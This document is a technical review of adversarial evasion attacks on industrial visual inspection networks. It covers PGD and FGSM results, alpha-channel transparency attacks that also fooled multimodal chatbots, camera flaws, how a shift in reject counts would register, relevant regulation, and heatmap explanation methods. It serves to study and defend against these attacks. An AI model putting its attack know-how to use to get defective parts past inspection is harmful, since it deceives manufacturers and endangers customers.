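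The detector is awkward to attack directly because its search for the nearest patch gives an unstable gradient. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the nearest-patch distances and computed the gradient through that network. They ran 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, raising the scores of good areas and lowering those of defective ones. They then tested a two-part defence. The first part scores eight slightly shifted copies of the image and takes the median score for each patch. The second is a small network that moves the patch descriptions back towards those of clean images.

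The table gives the results with four good examples per category. AUROC here measures how well the detector separates defective parts from good ones, not attacked images from clean ones.

| Collection | Clean | Attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked | Defended, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.977 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.895 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
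| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.763 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

Without the defence, the attack gave a randomly chosen good part in MVTec-AD a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen defective one about three times out of four. Using more examples of good parts barely raised the AUROC under attack, which was 0.208 with one example and 0.235 with eight. With the defence, it rose from 0.651 with one example to 0.826 with eight.

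The defence recovered much of the loss on MVTec-AD, but an attack adapted to it lowered the AUROC on MPDD to 0.554, close to chance. With the same budget, PatchGuard, a detector adversarially trained on a full set of good images, did better on VisA and MPDD but worse on MVTec-AD.

This is the clearest evidence that a perturbation of only eight grey levels can ruin an inspection model's performance. It is also close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the detector's internals and exactly where each defect was, and altered both good and defective images. An attacker who only wanted to get defective parts through would leave images of good parts unchanged, which would damage the ranking less.

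### Steel surfaces

In *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested YOLO on four kinds of steel defect. YOLO is a family of networks that draw a box around each object they find. The team measured average precision, which combines the share of boxes that are right with the share of defects found. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a box counts as right if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

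| Defect | Clean | ε = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazing | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Inclusion | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Rolled-in scale | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Scratches | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

These losses are small for such large perturbation budgets. Jiang and colleagues do not specify the scale, but if it runs from 0 to 1, even 0.05 is more than the 8/255 (about 0.03) that reversed the anomaly detector's ranking. They also do not name the attack method, and a weak attack would explain the small losses at least as well as a robust network would.

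Classifiers can also fail on degraded steel images without an attack. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, trained networks on 1,799 images from NEU-DET, a public collection covering six types of steel defect. Their best network was 99.26% accurate on clean test images. When they artificially degraded the images, accuracy fell to 87.78% at the mildest level and below 40% at stronger ones.

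At ε = 0.3, some of the lost accuracy may come from the poor quality of the altered images. An attack test that allows such large changes therefore needs a control in which random noise changes each pixel by the same amount. Neither of the Philips studies includes one.

### Pictures hidden in the transparency channel

Besides red, green and blue, some image formats store a fourth value for each pixel, the alpha channel, which sets how opaque the pixel is. A viewing program blends the pixel with the background, so a black pixel with zero opacity looks white on a white page. Most vision software ignores the alpha channel and passes the black pixel to the network. A person viewing the file can therefore see a different image from the one the network processes.

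*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) uses this difference in an attack that requires no gradients and no knowledge of the network. The attack succeeded every time on 100 image recognition systems, of which 98 discarded the alpha channel and two blended the image with a fixed background. None of the 20 people who looked at the images noticed anything unusual. The attack works only on grey images or grey areas, because opacity affects all three colours equally. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the idea to video.

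Two related studies applied transparency attacks to industrial parts. One of them, *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested the attack on a YOLO-based detector for defects in screw threads. The attack reduced the share of defects the detector found from 79.4% to 12.8%, and the share of its reports that were correct from 88.1% to 1.7%. A visible shift in colour balance reduced the share of defects found to 37.3%.

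Jiang and colleagues stored a picture of a cat in a file that looked like a screw thread, and three multimodal chatbots described such files as showing animals or other unrelated things. In their transparency experiments with YOLO, however, the researchers put the altered images in the training data, so those experiments measured poisoning, not evasion. For welds, circuit boards and metal cracks, they report how much the two versions of each image differed, but not the network's accuracy.

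Here, unlike under FGSM, accuracy can fall sharply even when the network classifies its input correctly. If the colour values contain a cat, a network that outputs "cat" is right about the input it received. The mistake happened earlier, when the software and the viewing program interpreted the same file differently.

Fu and colleagues recommend removing the alpha channel before the image reaches the network. This would not stop Xia and Chen's attack, which relies on the software removing that channel. To stop it, people and the network need to get the same picture. A factory could discard the channel as soon as a file arrives and show operators only the resulting image, so they would see the cat too. It could instead blend every file with one fixed background before any person or program uses it. Blending only for the network isn't enough, since the viewing program may use a different background.

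Jiang and colleagues' attack detector compares the two versions directly. It reconstructs the image with the channel discarded and the image as it would look on a white page, and then calculates a score:

*s* = (1 − overlap of the two brightness distributions) + mean squared difference between their pixels

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. At the chosen threshold, it missed 4.6% of the attacks and flagged 3.2% of the clean images, which would mean 320 false alarms a day on a line that inspects 10,000 clean products daily. Elsewhere, Jiang and colleagues report detecting every attack with no false alarms.

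If an image is fully opaque, its two versions are identical and *s* is 0, so false alarms can occur only when a clean image has some transparency. There is no reason for an inspection camera to add any, so a factory could use a simpler check and reject every image that isn't fully opaque. However, the detector cannot find ordinary FGSM or PGD attacks, because an opaque image scores 0 however much its colours have changed. The AUROC of 0.998 therefore applies only to transparency attacks.

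### Gaps in the evidence

None of these tests found the smallest perturbation that makes an inspection model fail, which a factory would need to know to judge its risk. The Philips studies report at most one setting for each attack, and their image sets are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests with other perturbation budgets. Khan and Krawczyk used public images but varied the budget (ε) only for the defended detector. Jiang and colleagues tested four budgets on steel images but didn't name the attack.

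There is also little evidence about attackers who lack the model's weights. The square and boundary attacks need only the network's outputs. The square attack did little harm to the cap classifier. Jiang and colleagues compared the boundary attack with FGSM on YOLO. Their table lists a 25.3% drop in average precision for the boundary attack and 15.2% for FGSM, but their text describes the same numbers as the precision that remained. *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (2019) found high success rates with both white-box and query-only attacks on a network that detects printing problems in chip designs, but its inputs were layouts rather than photographs. Neither Philips study tested attacks built on a substitute network.

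The measures also differ too much for a direct ranking of the results:

| Study | Parts and images | Model | Attack and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastasiou and colleagues | 592 shaver caps | Small CNN | Ten attacks; ε = 1.0 for FGSM, 0.3 for PGD | Large loss of accuracy under gradient attacks (two classes) |
| Anastasiou and colleagues | 3,564 logo prints | Small CNN | Same attacks and budgets | Slight loss under gradient attacks (two classes) |
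| Rožanec and colleagues | Soother parts, number not given | CNN | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, NewtonFool; ε not given | Accuracy from 93–98% to below 30%, or 84% under NewtonFool |
| Khan and Krawczyk | 33 categories in three public collections | Anomaly detector using DINOv2 | PGD, 8/255 | AUROC from 0.787–0.975 to 0.249–0.321 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Four types of steel defect | YOLO | Unnamed attack, ε = 0.20, scale not given | Average precision from 0.76–0.88 to 0.59–0.78 |
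| Fu and colleagues | Screw threads | YOLO-based detector | Transparency attack | Share of defects found from 79.4% to 12.8% |
| Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya | 1,799 steel surfaces | MobileNetV3-Large | No attacker, degraded images | Accuracy from 99.26% to 87.78%, and below 40% at stronger levels |

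## Could this happen on a production line, and what would it do to reliability?

In the previous section's tests, the attacker could already alter the images and, in most cases, knew the network's weights. In a factory, an attacker would have to gain that access and knowledge first.

### Where someone could alter the image

An attacker could alter an inspection image in front of the lens, inside the camera, on the connection to the server, or on the server itself. Anastasiou and colleagues note that the business process can look normal while an intruder manipulates the camera's data.

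Nozomi Networks, a security company, found nine security flaws in a Cognex smart camera that inspects parts and reads barcodes, and in the software that configures it. An attacker on the same network segment who can intercept traffic could use these flaws to take over the camera without an account. A user with restricted rights could gain full control. Someone with limited access to the workstation that configures the camera could tamper with the backup files, and the camera would run the altered tasks after an administrator restored them.

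The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described the flaws in its advisory *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware* (2025). They affect four series of cameras used in factories worldwide. Cognex calls these legacy products and advises customers to switch to newer ones, and Nozomi reported that the company planned no patches. An earlier CISA advisory, *Cognex 3D-A1000 Dimensioning System*, gives another industrial camera a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Attackers could exploit its flaws remotely to change passwords, bypass access controls and falsify password logs.

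Factories often run old equipment. *Cyber-Physical Security Vulnerabilities Identification and Classification in Smart Manufacturing* (Rahman and Shafae, 2025) describes manufacturers that still use Windows XP and Windows 7, which no longer receive security updates. Even when updates exist, a factory may put off installing them to avoid interrupting production.

Altering the scene requires no access to the network. An attacker could put a printed pattern on the part, but the pattern would have to work despite dust, glare, vibration and motion blur. ISAGCA's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest post on an industrial security alliance's blog, reports that environmental conditions reduced attack success by up to 64% in field tests, but does not describe the tests. None of the inspection studies in the previous section put a pattern on the part itself.

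An attacker could also target the lens. Earlier researchers fooled classifiers with a translucent sticker on the camera, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses a small scratch on the lens or its cover to mislead systems that judge depth. The sticker adds the same pattern to every image, which makes it easy to spot. To get double prints past the station at Drachten, such a pattern would have to make the network classify many different double prints as good without causing the line to discard good ones.

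### What the attacker would have to know

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, so an attacker must first obtain the network's weights or a good substitute. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that research on evasion attacks usually takes this step for granted. Security specialists call the step reconnaissance, and it gives defenders a chance to stop attackers before they alter an image.

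The paper reviews four documented cases, and in each of them the attackers or researchers could query the model, or a copy of it, as often as they liked:

- Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, left source code and credentials on a misconfigured server, from which an attacker could have downloaded model information.
- Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its spam model's outputs to the emails it scanned. Researchers collected these outputs and trained a substitute.
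- Kaspersky's researchers queried their own company's malware detector and trained a substitute on its answers.
- In China, two fraudsters modified a phone to bypass its camera and fed artificial faces directly to a facial recognition system. They used the resulting identities to issue fake tax invoices.

An inspection network usually has no public interface of this kind. At Drachten, the printer triggers the camera, so an outsider cannot send the network thousands of images. Anyone can buy a shaver and photograph it, but to build a good substitute, an outsider would also need pictures of defective prints taken under the station's lighting. The factory normally doesn't release those products or pictures.

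An attacker who stole the model file would avoid this problem. Rahman and Shafae cite research in which 44% of manufacturers had sensitive files that every employee could open. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a 2023 investigation by the security company Trend Micro, which found more than 8,000 private software stores that their owners had accidentally exposed to the internet. The stores contained over 1,000 different AI models, and about 70% of the stores also let outsiders change the contents.

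Computing time is unlikely to stop an attacker who has the model. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a network for small photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD succeeded in all 100 trials with an average of about seven queries, and a black-box attack also succeeded every time with about 63. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's steel classifier needed 0.06 seconds per image on a laptop processor. Even a line that inspects 20,000 parts a day has more than four seconds per part if it runs around the clock.

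### Why not simply change the verdict?

An intruder who controls the inspection server could change the signal it sends to pass or reject each part, so they wouldn't need an adversarial example.

Eykholt and colleagues make a similar objection to a 2023 paper in which a doctor or nurse hides improper access to a patient's file from a model that looks for unusual requests. The attacker has to know the model's internals and much of the access log. They argue that a doctor or nurse would need help from the IT department to get this information, and that someone in the IT department could bypass the model entirely.

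One reply is that altering the image leaves more consistent records than altering the decision. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's inspection system stores the original image, the predicted class, the confidence, the decision and a heatmap. If an intruder changed only the decision, it would no longer match the stored prediction. If the intruder altered the image before the system stored and classified it, the other entries would all be consistent with the stored image. An engineer who ran the network on that image again would get the same wrong answer.

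This advantage disappears when a person looks at the picture. A small perturbation leaves the defect visible, so the archive would hold a picture of a double print labelled "good". An intruder could avoid this by substituting an old picture of a good part, which would mislead both the network and the person and require no knowledge of the weights. Rahman and Shafae describe this more general threat, in which tampered sensors feed false data to the quality system and bypass inspection. The Chinese fraudsters also replaced the camera's input instead of subtly altering it.

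If an attacker reuses a picture, software can easily find the exact copy, and the picture may show the wrong serial number or surface texture. An adversarial example keeps the correct serial number and texture because it is made from an image of the current part. It would therefore suit an attacker who expects software to compare the records but doesn't expect anyone to look at the images.

The objection is weakest where the attacker cannot directly change the system's decision. At Drachten, the camera and the server that decides are separate machines, so taking over the camera does not give an intruder control of the decision. A dishonest supplier might have even less access. Rahman and Shafae warn that suppliers can tamper with the materials they deliver, and a supplier whose parts keep failing a customer's inspection would have a motive to make them pass. But the supplier would have to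 rely on a physical pattern, which is harder to get right than a change to a file.

### The record of incidents

Attackers have disrupted factories many times, but none of the examples in *ViSTR-GP* (2025) was an evasion attack. The paper lists a breach at a German steel mill in 2014, shutdowns at car plants caused by the WannaCry malware, and a 2019 attack on the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro.

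There appears to be no public record of an evasion attack on a factory's vision system. CISA's 2025 advisory on Cognex cameras reports no known public exploitation of the flaws it describes, and it mentions no attack using adversarial examples. Case studies 26 to 37 in MITRE ATLAS are four real incidents and eight exercises by researchers, none involving factory inspection. None of the eleven titles in an early MITRE list, *Case Studies Page*, mentions factory inspection either. News outlets do not seem to have reported such an attack in 2026.

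The closest real incident in those ATLAS case studies involved phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In 2022, researchers at Norton found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. These fooled the model that compares logos, but other parts of the system still flagged the websites. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the phishers used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than published attack algorithms. The early MITRE list also describes a red-team exercise, a test in which security staff play the attacker. The team queried a public version of an image model, then fooled the real product with changes too small for a person to notice.

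The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Manufacturers have little reason to announce that they shipped defective parts, and staff may not report an attack even internally. Rahman and Shafae cite a finding that 45% of enterprises have employees who conceal security incidents. An attack that only lets defects through might also look like an ordinary quality problem. Still, criminals have easier ways to make money from a factory. Ransomware can stop the whole plant, while an evasion attacker needs a reason to get particular parts past inspection.

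### What an attack would do to the daily counts

Suppose a line inspects 20,000 parts a day, of which 100 (0.5%) are defective. The inspection system catches 98% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. On an average day it rejects 297 parts, 98 defective and 199 good, and misses two defective parts.

If an attacker alters only the images of defective parts, and the system still catches 30% of them, escapes rise from 2 to 70 and total rejects fall from 297 to 229. The table compares this with two other attacks. In one, the attacker alters only a quarter of the images of defective parts. In the other, the attacker alters every image that the network would reject, and 70% of these then pass.

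| | Normal day | All defective images attacked | A quarter of them attacked | Every image due for rejection attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts caught | 98 | 30 | 81 | 29 |
| Escapes | 2 | 70 | 19 | 71 |
| False rejects | 199 | 199 | 199 | 60 |
| Total rejects | 297 | 229 | 280 | 89 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.3% |

Accuracy barely changes in the first two attacks and rises in the third, although 71 defective parts escape. The third attack causes 69 additional escapes but corrects 139 false rejects, so total mistakes fall.

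The number of rejects is more informative. If parts fail independently and the underlying rates stay fixed, the standard deviation of the daily count is roughly the square root of its average, or about 17 for an average of 297. A fall of 68 is about four standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. Many factories use control charts, which typically raise an alarm when a count moves more than three standard deviations from its average. Here the limits would be about 245 and 349, so a count of 229 would trigger the alarm.

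Attacking a quarter of the defective images would reduce the daily count of rejected parts by only 17, or one standard deviation. No single day would look unusual, yet more than nine times as many defective parts would pass inspection. If the rates were fixed, the average over about nine days would reveal the change.

Real defect rates, however, vary with materials, tool wear and machine settings. If the daily defect rate in the example has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, or 40 parts, the standard deviation of the reject count rises from 17 to about 42. The fall of 68 is then only 1.6 standard deviations.

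A real improvement in production could also produce the same count. If the defect rate fell from 0.5% to 0.15%, the system would reject about 229 parts without any attack. Checking the rejected parts wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because about 30 would be defective in either. The passed parts would include 70 defective ones under attack, but probably none or one after a real improvement. If the defect rate instead rose to 1.67% during the attack, the count would stay at 297 while 234 defective parts passed inspection.

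People may misread the evidence as well. Rahman and Shafae describe factories that set control limits only for the day shift, and operators and managers who don't know how to read control charts. They also cite two experiments in which researchers tampered with a part's design or machining file, and participants missed the tampering and blamed the production process for the incorrect parts. A falling reject count is even less likely to prompt an investigation, because it looks like an improvement.

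The example assumes that the attacker can tell which parts are defective. A stolen copy of the network is not enough for this, because it also rejects 199 good parts. An attacker who relied on the copy would have to alter all 297 images that it rejects, or a random selection of them. Letting 69 more defects through this way would reduce total rejects by about 208, or 12 standard deviations. To select only real defects, the attacker would need other information, such as which batch is faulty. An intruder who had caused the defects by tampering with the machines would know this.

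An attack that causes mass false rejects would be obvious at once. If it made the system reject 10% of good parts instead of 1%, the daily number of rejects would rise from 297 to 2,088, more than 100 standard deviations above normal. Reject bins would fill up within hours, and workers would find good parts in them. The attack could waste material and stop the line, but an attacker who only wants to stop production could instead use ordinary flaws in the cameras, some of which let an intruder disable a device.

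### Lighting, vibration and dust

On most days, a production line has small disturbances but no attacker. Lamps age, machines vibrate and dust settles on lenses. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya simulated some of these effects on their 270 test images of steel defects. They blurred each image, changed its brightness and added random noise, each with a separate 70% chance.

| Intensity | Blur radius (pixels) | Largest brightness change | Standard deviation of noise (grey levels) | Accuracy |
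|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 99.26% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 12% | 15 | 87.78% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 24% | 31 | 38.52% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 36% | 46 | 33.70% |

Guessing among the six types of defect would give about 17% accuracy. The experiment combined the three disturbances, so it doesn't show which one reduced accuracy the most. Blur and noise are more likely causes, because training had included small changes in brightness and contrast but no blur or noise. The test also didn't simulate dust on a lens, which would leave a spot in the same place in every picture. Every image in the collection shows a defect, so the test couldn't measure false rejects.

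The system sends a part to human review when the network's confidence is below 90% or its top two classes are less than ten percentage points apart. On the clean test images, this rule caught both of the network's mistakes, but it sent 237 of the 270 images to a person. At that rate, a line with 20,000 parts a day would need people to review about 17,600 of them.

Passing a noise test doesn't show that a network can resist an evasion attack, because random disturbances test it under typical conditions and an attacker looks for the worst change within a budget. The network used by Eykholt and colleagues was 93.07% accurate on clean photographs and 2.25% accurate under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The steel classifier was still 87.78% accurate when the noise alone had a standard deviation of 15 grey levels. The networks and images differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the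 earlier calculation, in which random changes mostly cancelled out.

Passing an attack test doesn't show that a network can cope with ordinary disturbances either. An attack test with a budget of 8/255 covers changes of at most eight grey levels per pixel. If a lamp dims by 12%, a pixel with a value of 200 falls to 176, a change of 24 levels, which is three times the budget. Vibration that shifts the image by one pixel can change values along a sharp edge by more than 100 levels. Both changes are outside the range the test covered, though a person would have no trouble with either image.

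Training for one kind of robustness can also make a network less accurate on clean images. Eykholt and colleagues tested an adversarially trained version of their network. It was 51.59% accurate under PGD, compared with 2.25% for the ordinary network, but only 82.60% accurate on clean images. In normal operation, it would make about two and a half times as many mistakes as the ordinary network.

If the simulated conditions resemble those on the line, a disturbance test can estimate how many parts the system will misjudge in a month. An attack test can show only how much damage a particular attacker could do, since the monthly number depends on whether anyone attacks and which parts they choose.

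### Legal duties and standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. It covers ordinary faults and errors as well as deliberate attacks. It explicitly names adversarial examples and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. It does not specify a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy under attack.

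Most quality inspection probably falls outside this article. Under the act as adopted in 2024, AI in an industrial machine is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the machine needs an independent conformity assessment. A vision system that stops a robot when a person comes too close might qualify. A network that only looks for double prints on shavers has no safety function. Inspecting a safety-critical product, such as a baby's soother, does not by itself make the inspection system a safety component of that product, although the manufacturer is still responsible for its safety.

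Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery start to apply on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028, so manufacturers need to check the current version of the act for the date.

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-related software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. These duties concern people's safety around the machine, so they would not normally cover an attack that only lets a badly printed logo through.

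The ISA/IEC 62443 series of industrial security standards covers automation and control systems whether or not they perform a safety function, so a factory can apply it to inspection cameras and servers. The standards call for dividing a plant's network into zones, controlling the connections between them, and choosing protections to match the expected attacker's capabilities. They are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. Following them can make it harder for an attacker to reach the camera or steal the model, but the model may still misclassify an altered image.

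## What do explanation methods compute, and why might an attack disturb them?

A classifier's answer alone may not show that an image has been altered, but an explanation method provides a second output to check. It takes an image, a trained network and a chosen class, and returns a score for each part of the image, usually drawn as a heatmap. The methods that matter most for detecting attacks are gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

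### Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad

Gradient saliency measures how strongly the class score responds to a small change in each pixel. Let *z* be the raw score of the chosen class, before softmax. One backward pass gives the slope of *z* at every pixel, and the method keeps the size of each slope but not its sign:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = |∂*z*/∂*x*(*i*, *j*)|

In a colour image, each pixel gets the largest of its three values, one per colour channel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw class score because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall.

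FGSM and gradient saliency do almost the same calculation. FGSM keeps only the signs of the loss gradient, while gradient saliency keeps only the magnitudes of the gradient of a class score.

Part of an image can have small slopes and still contribute a lot to the score. Suppose a second outline gives the network overwhelming evidence of a double print. Darkening the outline slightly may hardly change the score, so its slopes are small, although erasing it would change the answer.

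The maps also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction. It looked the same to a person and the network classified it correctly all the way, but the slopes at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to *n* copies of the image and averages the copies' maps:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noise)

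"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that averaging saliency maps over noisy copies of an image worked well when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, or about 25 to 51 grey levels. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Averaging could reduce false alarms in attack detection, because raw saliency maps vary even between harmless versions of an image, but it might also remove traces of an attack.

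### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional feature maps instead of on the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose this layer because its filters respond to meaningful parts of objects but still retain their rough positions. The method has three steps:

1. Run the network on the image and store the last feature maps, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on.
2. Compute the slope of the class score *z* at every position in every map, and average the slopes over the *N* positions in each map. This gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)
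3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU: heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ)

Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each two by two cells, and its input is a double print. *A*₁ responds to stray outlines and *A*₂ to clean letter edges. The chosen class is "double print".

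| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*₁ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Slopes for *A*₁ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | α₁ = 0.5 |
| *A*₂ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | |
| Slopes for *A*₂ | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | α₂ = −0.25 |
| 0.5*A*₁ − 0.25*A*₂ | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| Heatmap after ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The heatmap highlights only the top left cell, where *A*₁ is strongest. But averaging the slopes discards their positions, a limitation that *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) points out. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own slope instead of by the average. In the example, this gives 0.8 for the top left cell and 1.2 for the top right (0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 4), so the top right cell becomes the brightest.

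Grad-CAM's output is also coarse. EfficientNet-B0 (Tan and Le, 2019) reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to final feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so its heatmap has only 49 values, each for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Software then stretches the heatmap to the size of the image, which makes it look smooth but adds no detail. FGSM noise can change sign from one pixel to the next, which is too fine for the heatmap to show directly, so the noise can only affect the heatmap by changing the feature maps or their weights.

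### LIME

LIME needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it explains an image:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its output *f* for the chosen class.
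4. Fit a linear model *g* that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible.

The fit minimizes the sum of π · (*f* − *g*)² over all copies, where π is larger for copies that resemble the original. A superpixel's score is its coefficient in the linear model. The user also limits the number of superpixels in the explanation, for example to ten.

Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one of the Inception network's predictions with LIME. Newer hardware is much faster, but LIME still has to run the network on every altered copy of the image, which is a burden on a production line with only a few seconds per part.

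LIME can also miss influences that cover the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a decision that no selection of superpixels can explain. An FGSM perturbation also covers every superpixel, so LIME cannot separate its effect from that of the object underneath.

### SHAP

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members in game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of an input as the members and the network's output as the winnings. A part's score is the average amount by which the output changes when that part becomes visible, over all the orders in which the parts could appear. For *M* parts, the score of part *i* is

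φᵢ = Σ (|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!) · (*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*))

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts, and *f*(*S*) is the expected output when only the parts in *S* are known.

Suppose a logo has two halves and the chosen class is "good". The network's expected output is 0.2 with neither half visible, 0.5 with only the left half, 0.3 with only the right half and 0.9 with both. The left half adds 0.3 if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears second, so its score is the average, 0.45. The right half adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its score is 0.25. The two scores sum to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

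Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that also satisfy two other conditions. Missing parts must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before.

An exact calculation is rarely possible, since even 20 superpixels have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates the scores by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the copies differently. Deep SHAP is faster and passes contributions back through the network's layers. Both usually assume that the parts of the input are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not. The scores also depend on which images the software uses to fill in the hidden parts.

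| Method | Access to the network | Main work per image | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Weights | One backward pass | One value per pixel |
| SmoothGrad | Weights | About 50 backward passes | One value per pixel |
| Grad-CAM | Weights | One partial backward pass | One value per feature-map cell |
| LIME | Outputs only | Many runs on altered copies | One value per superpixel |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Many runs on altered copies | One value per part |
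| Deep SHAP | Weights | Backward passes with reference images | One value per pixel |

### Why an attack might change the map, or leave it alone

A perturbation first changes the outputs of the early filters, and later layers can amplify these changes. By the last convolutional layer, feature maps that normally respond to a different class may have become active. Grad-CAM multiplies these maps by averaged gradients, which also change, so an attack can move the highlighted area.

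But the attacker only has to change which class scores highest, and the evidence for the wrong class may be in the same place as the evidence for the right one. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from an ordinary mistake, in which the Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric. LIME traced the answer to the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Similarly, a network that mistakes a double print for a good one may still rely on the letters. Nur and Sadat's attacks sharply reduced accuracy but hardly changed how well three methods' heatmaps overlapped with the object.

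Grad-CAM can also miss part of what an attack does, because it explains only one class's score. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between scores, as Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) stress in *DiffGradCAM*. For example, if "double print" has a raw score of 4 and "good" has a score of 1, an attack that lowers "double print" to 0.5 makes "good" the top class, though its score is still 1. The heatmap for "good" might look the same as before the attack. DiffGradCAM instead explains the difference between the chosen class's score and a summary of the others, such as their average. Piland and colleagues developed it to counter model tampering, in which someone trains a network to give misleading heatmaps without losing accuracy. Their tests therefore don't show whether it reveals evasion attacks.

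Exact SHAP values, by contrast, have to change when the output does. If an attack lowers the output for "double print" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the base value stays the same, their sum must also fall by 0.8. This sum adds no information beyond the output, so SHAP can provide new evidence of an attack only through how the values are distributed over the image.

### The predicted class as a confound

A heatmap always belongs to one class, and software usually draws it for the class that the network predicts. The map can therefore change simply because the prediction changed. In the Grad-CAM example, the feature maps can stay exactly the same while the heatmap for another class looks completely different. The weights for the other two classes are invented, like the rest of the example:

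| Class | α₁ | α₂ | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double print | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interrupted print | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

Switching from "double print" to "good" moves the highlighted area, while switching to "interrupted print" barely does. Neither change requires an attacker.

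The problem is clearest in a linear classifier with one weight per pixel for each class. The saliency map for a given class shows only the size of that class's weights, so it is the same for every image and an attack can't change it. But if the software draws the map for the predicted class, a successful attack replaces one class's map with another's. A wrong answer on an unaltered image causes the same replacement.

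Selvaraju and colleagues avoided this switch when they attacked a photograph of a dog and a cat. The network classified the photograph as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence, but the heatmaps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the right animals. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. But inspection software would not have the true class, and would normally draw the map for "airliner".

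Ordinary classification errors can also produce strange heatmaps. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a husky on snow as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow. A factory network that had learned to rely on a shadow or a fixture could produce an equally odd map without any attack.

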